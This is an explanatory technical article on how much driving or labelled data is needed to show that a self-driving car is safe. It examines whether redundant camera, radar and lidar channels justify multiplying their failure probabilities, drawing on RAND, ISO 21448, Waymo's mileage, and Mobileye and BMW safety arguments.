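# Redundant sensors and the independence assumption in safety arguments for automated driving

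## How many miles would it take to prove a self-driving car safe by driving it?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car in place of a human driver. Its perception system has to work out where other cars are and whether a shape at the kerb is a child or a bin. Developers commonly build the perception system from three kinds of sensor. A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction, which is enough to read a sign or tell a cyclist from a post, but a single image does not measure distance directly. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, but radar captures shape only coarsely. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, often fine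 enough to show the outline of a pedestrian. Software, mostly neural networks trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a list of objects.

A set of sensors with its own software forms a *channel* if it can detect everything the car must react to without help from other sensors. A car with a camera channel and a separate radar-and-lidar channel has *redundancy* because more than one channel can do the same job. A channel can fail to report a real hazard, which is a *miss*, or report a hazard that isn't there, which is a *ghost*. A miss can lead to a collision, and a ghost can make the car brake hard for no reason with another car close behind. Some developers multiply the failure probabilities of separate channels and argue that testing the channels takes far less driving than testing the whole car. How much driving this saves depends on how much the whole car would need.

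The *failure rate* of a perception system is the expected number of safety-relevant perception failures per hour of driving. The *mean time between failures* is one divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 0.0001 per hour means an average of 10,000 hours between failures. Road statistics measure deaths, injuries and crashes per mile, but the arithmetic is the same for any rare event and any unit of driving.

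### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has a true rate of r failures per mile, where r is tiny. It gets through one mile without a failure with probability 1 − r, and through n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a rate of r or worse. If the rate really were r, a clean record over n miles would still turn up by luck with probability e^(−rn), so the tester keeps driving until that probability has fallen to 5%:

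e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05)/r = 2.996/r, or about 3/r.

The car has to cover three times the mean distance between failures without a failure. The remaining 95% is the *confidence level*, which means that a car with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This does not mean the car has a 95% probability of being safe. That probability would also depend on how plausible it was, before any driving, that the car was safe. The derivation also assumes that r stays constant throughout the drive and that the test miles resemble the miles the car will face later.

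Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% it gives about 420 million.

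This test requires the least driving possible, but a good car would often fail it. A car twice as safe as human drivers would be involved in an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of having none. A car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked two harder questions: how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate with some precision, and how far it must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers by a given margin.

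| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

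The second row uses the relative uncertainty of a count of x events, which is about 1.96/√x. A precision of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In the third row, *power* is the probability that the test detects a real improvement. The chance of detecting a 20% improvement is 50% with 5 billion miles and 80% with 11 billion. The distance required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the car's death rate and the human one, so detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100-car fleet.

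Kalra and Paddock thought even these figures were optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as a known constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved. Their estimates in years are out of date because they assume a fleet of 100 cars and fleets are now much larger, but their estimates in miles still hold. The contrast between the columns is probably the most useful result in the report, because it shows that test driving can settle questions about crashes and injuries but has almost no chance of settling those about deaths before release.

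### From miles to labelled frames

Counting crashes tests the whole car. Testing perception alone requires comparing what the software reported with a trusted record of what was there, which for camera images usually means frames labelled by hand. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated how many such frames a direct proof would take in Germany. They started from the 3,046 road deaths of 2019, a rate of 4.0 per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. They then multiplied by a series of factors to reach their estimate.

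| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | German statistics; the tenfold margin in the high case is ad hoc |
| Distance driven per labelled frame | 10 m | 1 m | ad hoc |
| Multiple needed for statistical evidence | 2.99 | 9.21 | zero-failure rule at 95% and 99.99% confidence |
| Extra safety that people expect of machines | 10 | 100 | ad hoc |
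| Share of the tolerated risk left to perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | ad hoc |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | product of the above |

The ad hoc entries have sensible reasons behind them. Some crashes kill several people, and many of the dead did not cause the crash, so the average driver covers more than 250 million kilometres per death caused. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would be wasteful. Perception errors can be allowed only part of the risk budget because driving also causes deaths in other ways. Gottschalk and his co-authors also considered skipping frames with no other road user, but decided against it because fatal crashes with driver-assistance systems have begun in scenes that a human would have called harmless.

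The high case is about 15,000 times the low one, and the choice of confidence level accounts for only a factor of three. The remaining factor of about 5,000 comes from ranges that Gottschalk and colleagues say they chose by judgement. The sourced part of the calculation gives a much smaller distance of 750 million kilometres (250 million times three), or about 470 million miles. This is longer than the RAND figure because German roads are safer per kilometre than American ones.

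The conclusion doesn't depend very much on the guesses. At the lowest price per label, the low case costs 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Dropping the demand for extra safety and giving perception the whole risk budget would still leave 75 billion frames, which would cost about 58 billion euros to label. A large company could conceivably spend that once, but not for every new version of the software. Automatic labelling would lower the price, but someone would then have to show that the labels were right.

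### The driving requirement in ISO 21448

Manufacturers do set test distances, usually for narrower functions and more common events. They are guided by ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed, such as when a working radar misidentifies a drain cover as a stopped car. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the standard's worked example of an automatic emergency brake.

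The danger in the example is that the car brakes for an object that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it. Such braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions among human drivers, a rate calculated by dividing the yearly number of these collisions by the yearly distance that all vehicles drive. A safety factor of at least one can tighten the limit. By the zero-failure rule, the required distance is then −ln(α)/A, where A is the tolerated rate per kilometre and α is one minus the confidence level. If the car brakes for nothing before it has covered this distance, it has failed, and depending on how severe the event was, the manufacturer has to change the system and begin a new test. The manufacturer may not keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system more chances to pass by luck.

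ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level, so the manufacturer chooses one. The standard's example uses 67%, which gives a brake exactly at the limit a one-in-three chance of passing. That is lenient by the standards of most sciences. Betschinske and colleagues write that going from 67% to 99% multiplies the required distance by 4.6. Their formula gives about 4.2, because 67% takes 1.11 times the mean distance between events and 99% takes 4.61 times. Their 4.6 seems to compare the 99% distance with the mean distance instead of with the 67% distance.

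All this is feasible for an emergency brake because rear-end collisions are common. Betschinske and colleagues point out that for self-driving cars, the same derivation gives distances that nobody can drive. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer document on automated driving systems. The draft suggests that a level 3 system, which drives by itself under set conditions and may ask the human to take over, needs about as much road testing as today's level 2 systems, which a driver supervises throughout. Without a supervising driver, the tolerable failure rate should be lower, so the formula should give a longer distance. The suggested amount seems to be based more on what manufacturers can afford to drive than on a risk calculation.

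### What Waymo's miles can settle

Waymo has now driven about as far as the zero-failure rule requires. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, Fortune) reports that the company's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

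That is within two percent of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this proves little about deaths. The rule works only for a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. That reasoning is sound, since human drivers at the 2013 national rate would be involved in about three deaths over this distance, and it would be hard to tell whether a count of one or two reflected safer driving or chance.

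For injury-causing crashes, however, Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that is roughly 180 crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 1,020, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Although 3 is a small count, even its upper 95% bound, just under 8, is less than a seventh of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 68% reduction is smaller than those Waymo reports, though the two analyses cover different events and distances.

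For the places and period it covers, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. It is less clear how far this holds elsewhere or at other times. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles, and none of the five areas gets appreciable snow. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing that incident and a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. But it had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, and 271 million miles on city streets could not have shown whether the correction worked on freeways.

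A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of roads, weather and traffic, so driving the same car in new territory can also change the rate. In autumn 2026, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 additional square miles across five cities, three of which (Nashville, Orlando and San Diego) do not appear in the crash comparison.

The car also changes over time. On October 6 Waymo (2026) announced a new version of the Ojai, one of its vehicles, and the company revises its software continually. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these constant changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. These are fair reasons to pool the miles when describing what the fleet has done so far, which is how Waymo presents the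 data. Waymo decides whether to release a new version using a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Applied strictly, the zero-failure rule would restart the count with every release that might alter the failure rate. A fleet that covers five million miles a week would then need more than a year of unchanged software to reach 275 million. In practice nobody does this, and treating the older miles as worthless would be odd when most of the code and most of the streets are the same. But Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. How much the old miles should count therefore depends on what changed and what it could affect. An engineer has to argue that from the design, because it can't be determined from the mileage.

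## How is combining sensors supposed to cut the miles?

Since 2017 the Israeli company Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has argued that the right sensor design can replace most of this driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours. They aimed for one per billion hours, because they assumed that society would accept self-driving cars only if they were about a thousand times safer than people. (The human figure is rough. At their assumed 30 miles per hour, the American death rate of 2013 works out at about one per three million hours.)

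A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, and the zero-failure rule asks for three times that distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors treat planning and perception separately. Planning software decides what the car does, and other drivers react to its decisions, so recordings are a poor test of it. For planning they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and right of way. They argue that RSS keeps the car from causing a crash as long as it perceives the road correctly. Perception is easier to test because the car's decisions have little effect on what its sensors record. Engineers can record sensor data once, replay it through each new version of the software instead of driving again, and compare the output with a trusted record of the road, the *reference truth*. Collecting a billion hours of recordings would still require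 3.3 million cars to record all their driving for a year, at the American average of about 300 hours a year.

### Why a vote squares the failure probability

A miss or a ghost is safety-critical if it makes the software wrong about whether the situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car with three separately built channels, each using a different technology. Each channel classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. A miss by one channel therefore does no harm unless another channel misses as well, and the same is true of ghosts.

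*Statistical independence* means that the failure of one channel leaves the probability that another fails unchanged. The probability of a *joint failure*, in which two channels fail on the same hazard at the same time, is then the product of their separate probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for something weaker, which they call one-sided c-approximate independence:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(channel 1 fails) × P(channel 2 fails)

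The number c is a *dependence factor*. At c = 1, a joint failure is no more likely than independence predicts, and at c = 10 it is at most ten times as likely. The condition is one-sided, with no lower limit, because channels that fail together less often than independence predicts only make the car safer.

Suppose each channel misses with probability at most p. Any pair then misses together with probability at most cp². Three channels form three pairs, so the probability that at least two miss is at most 3cp². (This sum counts a triple miss three times, so the true value is slightly lower.) The same reasoning gives 3cp² for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

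With c = 1 and a target of one error per billion hours, 6p² = 10^−9, so p = 1.3 × 10^−5. Each channel can then have up to one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10^5 examples for each channel can replace 10^9 examples for the whole system.

The number of miles saved depends on c, and any two failures satisfy the inequality if c is large enough. If the channels always failed together, c would be 1/p, or about 77,000, and voting would not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons to expect a small c, but they do not measure it.

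### From three channels to two

Mobileye's later versions of the argument use two channels. In *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2018), announced a test fleet of 100 cars that at first drove on cameras alone. Mobileye would then add radar and lidar as a second channel that could also drive the car by itself. Shashua called this "true redundancy" and contrasted it with *early fusion*, which merges the data from several sensors before the software detects objects, leaving only one detector to test. He calculated that demonstrating a rate of one potentially fatal sensing failure per billion hours would take a billion hours of data for an early-fusion system, but only the square root of that, about 30,000 hours, for a car with two channels.

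With only two channels, a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement. To square the probability of a miss, the car therefore has to react whenever either channel reports a hazard, even if the report is false.

Shashua's figure of tens of thousands of hours leaves out the confidence level, but adding one changes it little. If two independent channels have hourly failure rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both run for n hours without a failure is e^(−n(p₁ + p₂)). If the product of the two rates is 10^−9 or more, their sum is at least 2 × √(10^−9), or 6.3 × 10^−5. The probability that neither channel fails is then below 5% once n reaches about 47,000 hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is 1.4 million miles, compared with 90 billion for a direct test at the same confidence. Shashua's figure is therefore fair, provided that the channels are independent and that multiplying hourly rates makes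 sense.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) gives the simplest version of the argument. Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, argues that if mud covers the front camera or a large metal plate on the road disrupts the radar, a car that relies on all its sensors together may no longer be able to interpret the road, but a car with two complete channels can continue on the unaffected one.

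Weast counts a sensing error as a failure only if it could stop the car from following the RSS rules. Overlooking an object 50 metres off the road does not count, and he doubts that missing an object in one video frame out of 60 should. He also treats ghosts as a matter of comfort as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, whereas the 2017 paper counted them as dangerous. Both choices lower the failure rate recorded for each channel. Discounting single-frame misses is reasonable, since a car can usually brake just as well a sixtieth of a second later. Discounting ghosts is harder to defend because, as Weast points out, drivers often follow too closely.

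He starts from a human driver who causes an injury accident once in 50,000 hours. He argues that a car should do much better, because a million cars that each failed once in a million hours would produce an accident every hour the fleet drove. He therefore asks for at least ten million hours between failures. For a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel that each fail once in 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours between failures of the car. Several of his conversions are wrong.

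| Weast's quantity | His figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours at 30 mph | 30 billion miles | 300 million miles |
| 100 million hours compared with the human 50,000 | 10,000 times safer | 2,000 times safer |
| 10,000 hours at two hours a day | 10 years | about 14 years |
| 100 million hours at two hours a day | 10,000 years | about 137,000 years |

The 30 billion miles may come from the 2017 paper, where they correspond to a target of a billion hours. The error matters most because Weast uses the figure to show that direct testing is infeasible with even the largest fleet. The correct figure, 300 million miles, is only slightly more than Waymo's 271 million. Confirming it at 95% confidence would take 900 million miles with a clean record, or about three and a half years for a fleet that drives five million miles a week. That is impractical for software that changes every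 few weeks, but conceivable. Weast's case is stronger for the 100 million hours he says the two channels achieve, because confirming that directly would take nine billion miles.

Weast's estimate of "a few months" for testing the separate channels holds up. Showing 10,000 hours between failures at 95% confidence requires 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. At two hours a day, that takes five months.

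The figure of 50,000 hours for human drivers is less reliable. It matches a calculation in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, which divides 3.2 trillion miles a year by 6 million injury accidents and assumes an average speed of 10 miles per hour. At the 30 miles per hour that Weast uses for the test fleet, the same data give about 18,000 hours. The 6 million also appears to be a count of all reported crashes, since Kalra and Paddock's rates imply about 6 million reported crashes over that distance but only about 2.5 million injuries.

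### Mobileye's figures since then

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (December 2020) put the requirement for each channel at tens of thousands of hours "instead of millions". The company's current product page, *True Redundancy*, gives the same figure for a channel but compares it with hundreds of millions of hours for early fusion, which must be repeated with every software update.

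| Source | Data for one combined system | Data for each separate channel |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017 | 1 billion examples | about 100,000 examples (three channels) |
| Shashua, May 2018 | 1 billion hours | about 30,000 hours |
| Weast, September 2020 | 100 million hours | 10,000 hours |
| Mobileye, December 2020 | "millions" of hours | tens of thousands of hours |
| Mobileye, current page | hundreds of millions of hours | tens of thousands of hours |

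The current pair of figures fits the square-root rule, since the square root of a few hundred million is between 10,000 and 30,000. The pair from December 2020 does not fit, because the square root of a few million is only one or two thousand. That comparison was probably worded loosely.

Mobileye still writes on its safety methodology page that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities for the two subsystems. In its annual report for 2025, it claims a "quadratic improvement" from a design that fails only if two subsystems fail concurrently. It also describes its new imaging radar, which is meant to reduce the need for expensive lidars, as having "almost fully independent failure modes" compared with the cameras.

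The target has become less ambitious. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require a mean time between failures at least as good as that of human drivers, and separately require the elimination of unreasonable risk. The lower target makes direct testing much easier, but it also shows how low the requirement for each channel can be under the multiplication argument. If Weast's human figure of 50,000 hours were the whole target, each channel would need to average only √50,000, or about 224, hours between failures. A camera system that failed that often would seem a poor basis for a driverless car, however well the radar performed.

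### How long does a failure last?

Shashua has compared the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking, as Mobileye quotes him, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" The answer depends on how long a crashed phone stays down. Two phones that each crash once a month and restart within a minute will almost never be down together, but if each crash takes a day to repair, both will be down at the same time before long.

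The arithmetic for cars has the same gap. Weast multiplies 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours and writes the result as 100 million hours, although hours times hours gives square hours. Similarly, multiplying two failure rates of 10^−4 per hour gives 10^−8 per hour squared, which has to be multiplied by a length of time to become a failure rate.

A short derivation shows which length of time this is. Suppose two independent channels each fail λ times an hour and each failure lasts d hours. Channel A is then down for a fraction λd of the time. Channel B begins λ failures an hour, and a fraction λd of them begin while A is down, which makes λ²d overlaps an hour. There are just as many in which A fails while B is down. Overlaps therefore begin at a rate of about 2λ²d per hour, as long as λd is small. This is a derivation from constant rates and independence, not a measurement. For Weast's λ of 10^−4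 it gives:

| Duration of each failure | Overlaps per hour | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6 × 10^−12 | 180 billion hours |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^−8 | 50 million hours |
| 100 hours | 2 × 10^−6 | 500,000 hours |

Weast's figure of 100 million hours is correct if every failure lasts exactly half an hour. Low sun might blind a camera for a second as the car turns, while mud could cover the lens for an hour. A sensor knocked slightly out of line could give wrong positions for 100 hours if no self-test detected the fault. If three cars each had one of these kinds of failure, at the same rate per channel, their rates of overlapping failures would differ by a factor of up to 360,000. A tester who wants to multiply channel failure rates therefore has to measure how long failures last as well as how often they begin.

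The figure for one-second failures is implausibly good. It amounts to about 20 million years of continuous driving, and some event that affects both channels would make them fail together long before then.

### Counting encounters instead of hours

The overlap formula suits a blinded or broken sensor, which can fail whether or not anything is in front of the car. But a channel can miss a hazard only when one is present, and both channels then face it at the same moment. It is therefore more natural to measure the fraction of hazards each channel misses, which has no time unit.

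*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour without the driver watching the road. The paper illustrates the argument with an example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar trigger the brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. The example's numbers were chosen for clarity, not realism. In a sample of 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one, and the third misses two.

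Someone who treats every failure probability as equally plausible before the test should then expect a sensor that missed k times in n encounters to miss with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two of three independent sensors miss is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10^−5.

Testing the whole system without looking inside it would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate. Voting therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that this "first analysis" assumes independence.

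They also show where such demands come from. Suppose that every 50 hours, on average, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. If the automated car does not react, it hits the vehicle, and one such collision in ten causes an injury of a given severity. To keep these injuries to one per billion hours, the car may fail in only one encounter in two million. Showing this directly takes at least two million successful encounters, or 100 million hours of ordinary driving. With three independent channels and a two-out-of-three vote, each channel may miss one encounter in about 2,450, found by solving 3p² = 5 × 10^−7, where p is the probability that a channel misses an encounter. A manufacturer could stage that many encounters on a test track.

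Weast's calculation also implicitly assumes one hazard an hour. If hazards arrive h times an hour and each channel misses λ of them an hour, each channel misses a fraction λ/h of the hazards. If the channels' misses are independent on each hazard, both miss a fraction (λ/h)², or λ²/h hazards an hour. With λ = 10^−4 and one hazard an hour, that is 10^−8 joint misses an hour, or one every 100 million hours, as Weast found. With one hazard every 50 hours, as in the BMW example, it is 5 × 10^−7, or one every two million hours. Each channel still misses as many hazards an hour, but out of fewer hazards, so both are more likely to miss the same one. Squaring an hourly rate can therefore understate the danger from rare hazards even if the channels are independent on each one.

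### Why would the channels fail independently?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that c is small. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that cameras then miss objects, while lidar detects nonexistent ones, or ghosts, because of reflections from particles in the air. Since their proof treats misses and ghosts separately, weather that causes misses in one channel and ghosts in another need not make both fail in the same way.

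They also have a defence against two channels detecting a ghost at once in heavy fog. A channel affected by fog will report that high speed is dangerous, so the car slows down, and an unnecessary emergency stop from low speed does little harm. This is a sensible design, but it relies on the affected channel to detect the fog.

The defence against joint misses is weaker. Reflections from droplets can cause false detections in a lidar, but this does not mean that the lidar still detects the pedestrian behind them. *What makes cameras, radar and lidar fail at the same time?* covers the evidence on weather. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also offer no argument that radar and lidar are nearly independent, although their proof requires this of all three pairs of channels.

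Each channel is allowed only one safety-critical miss in 77,000 hours, or almost nine years of continuous driving. Thick fog is much more common than that in most places, so a camera channel that missed hazards whenever it was foggy would exceed this limit. A channel that meets the limit must already cope with fog, or detect it and slow down. A channel good enough for the multiplication has therefore already overcome most of its sensor's well-known weaknesses. The remaining failures are rare ones that the developers have not managed to remove, and we can infer little from the physics of fog and metal about whether different channels' failures coincide.

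Journalists challenged the assumption early on. Ars Technica's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* (2018) accepted that different sensors have different strengths, but called it a much bigger leap to assume their failures are uncorrelated. It quotes Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but found this one hard to believe. "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice," he said. Yoshida's *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (2018), published the same month, asked how anyone could validate the safety of such cars.

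Mobileye later ran two separate development fleets, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. This is good evidence that each channel can drive a car by itself, which can't be said of many designs with several sensors. But to find out whether both channels would miss the same pedestrian, both have to observe the same hazards, and the two fleets drove on different roads.

Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, raised another objection in the Ars Technica article, that the software combining the channels can have bugs. The car has only one such component, so its failure rate adds to the channels' joint failure rate. If two channels fail together once per billion hours and the combining software fails once per ten million hours, the car fails about once per ten million hours, however good the channels are. Werling and colleagues address this by keeping BMW's brake voter so simple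 that they assume it always works as specified. That assumption is plausible for a component that only counts braking requests, but less so for software that must decide whether a camera and a radar have detected the same object.

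## Does it matter how the sensors are combined?

Multiplying failure probabilities makes sense only if each channel detects objects by itself and the car combines the results afterwards, an approach called *late fusion*. The drawback of late fusion is that the car can't use a faint trace in one sensor to help interpret a faint trace in another.

### A pedestrian at night

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat is crossing an unlit road 60 metres ahead of the car. In the camera image, the coat is a patch slightly darker than the asphalt. Five of the lidar's pulses bounce back from it. The radar receives a weak echo, with almost the same frequency shift as for a stationary object because the pedestrian is walking across the road, not towards the car.

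With late fusion, each channel detects objects using only its own sensor's data. Dark patches are usually shadows, five lidar points could be spray or leaves, and many roadside objects return weak radar echoes. If a channel reported every such trace, the car would brake constantly, so each channel reports only traces above a threshold. Here all three traces fall below their thresholds. The combining software therefore receives three empty lists, and no voting rule can recover the pedestrian from them.

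With early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors. A dark patch in the camera image could be a shadow, but a shadow doesn't reflect laser pulses. If five lidar points and a radar echo come from the same spot, the three signals are much stronger evidence together than separately. The network can therefore report a pedestrian that each channel would have discarded on its own.

Adding sensor scores before deciding can produce fewer errors than voting on each sensor's separate decision. Suppose each of three sensors produces a score that averages 0 on an empty road and 4 when a pedestrian is there, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, a single sensor misses 2.3% of pedestrians and falsely reports one on 2.3% of empty roads. A two-out-of-three vote cuts both error rates to 0.15%. If software adds the three scores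 instead, the sum averages 0 on an empty road and 12 with a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of √3. A threshold of 6 is then 3.46 standard deviations from either average, and both error rates fall to 0.027%, about a sixth of the vote's. The vote is less accurate because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Real sensor noise is less regular than this, and both methods would do worse if the errors were correlated.

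The better detector is harder to test. By the zero-failure rule, confirming a miss probability of 0.027% takes about 11,000 encounters without a miss, compared with about 130 to confirm 2.3% for a single channel. A tester also can't work out the merged network's error from tests of its parts, because the network does not simply add their scores. How it treats a faint camera image depends on what the lidar returned at the same moment. Late fusion can recover some of the lost information if the channels pass on scores instead of yes-or-no reports, but then the combining software does part of the detecting and needs testing as a detector.

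Mobileye doubts that early fusion achieves its theoretical advantage. In their 2024 talk *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz present a theorem about a toy problem in which the right answer is either +1 or −1. A radar input and a lidar input each give the answer directly, and each is wrong with a small probability ε. The camera's answer is equally reliable, but the network has to multiply three inputs together to find it, which represents the greater difficulty of interpreting images. Three networks, each trained on one sensor and combined by majority vote, easily reach an error of about ε². A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as the camera network alone takes to train.

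A single network trained on all the sensors learns the easy inputs first. After that, the camera can improve the answer only where radar and lidar disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples, so the network has few examples left for learning to use the camera. With ε at one in a thousand, training would take about a thousand times as long. This is a good argument for training each sensor's part of the network separately at first, but it doesn't show that merging the parts afterwards would be worse than voting.

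### What the combining rule does to misses and ghosts

Suppose two independent channels each miss a hazard with probability m and report a ghost in any given second of clear road with probability g. If the car reacts when *either* channel reports a hazard, it misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, with probability m², but it brakes for a ghost in any given second with probability 1 − (1 − g)² = 2g − g², or about 2g. If the car reacts only when *both* channels report a hazard, it misses a hazard with probability about 2m and brakes for a ghost with probability g².

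For three equally good channels and a two-out-of-three vote, the formula from BMW's pedestrian example becomes 3m² − 2m³, or about 3m². The same formula applies to ghosts, with g in place of m. The table uses illustrative values of m = 1/1,000 and g = 1/100,000 and assumes each ghost lasts one second.

| The car brakes when a hazard is reported by | Misses | With m = 1/1,000 | Ghosts per second | Average time between needless brakings |
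|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only channel | m | 1 in 1,000 | g | 28 hours |
| either of two | m² | 1 in 1 million | about 2g | 14 hours |
| both of two | about 2m | 1 in 500 | g² | 2.8 million hours |
| any of three | m³ | 1 in 1 billion | about 3g | 9 hours |
| two of three | about 3m² | 1 in 333,000 | about 3g² | 930,000 hours |

A calculation that counts only misses will always favour braking whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues describe subsystems that can each trigger a detection alone, and count the system as failed only when all of them are wrong at once. Their formula therefore leaves out the extra false detections that this arrangement produces. Mobileye does count them, and rejects braking on any one of three sensors because it would triple the probability of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next.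 Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

In the table's example, a car driven two hours a day would brake hard needlessly about once a week under the "either" rule, and each time the driver behind might run into it. Whether the second channel is worth this risk depends on how often real hazards occur. If one occurs every 50 hours, as in BMW's example of a partly blocked lane, a single channel misses one hazard every 50,000 hours. Adding a second channel under the "either" rule prevents nearly all of these misses but adds one needless braking every 28 hours, or about 1,800 for each miss prevented. If more than one in 1,800 needless brakings does as much harm as a missed hazard, the second channel makes the car more dangerous.

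A developer can reduce ghosts by making each channel slower to report, but the car may then brake too late for real obstacles. Werling and colleagues treat avoiding unnecessary hard braking as a separate safety requirement. In their simulation of the partly blocked lane, the channels braked late mainly because of debouncing, which requires a detection to persist before it counts. The delay pushed the risk from this one scenario above the limit for the whole system. They could not shorten the delay without causing more false braking, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

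### When the channels disagree

Each of these rules determines in advance which channel the car will rely on. A third channel makes a majority vote possible, but some component still has to apply the rule, and all the channels depend on that component.

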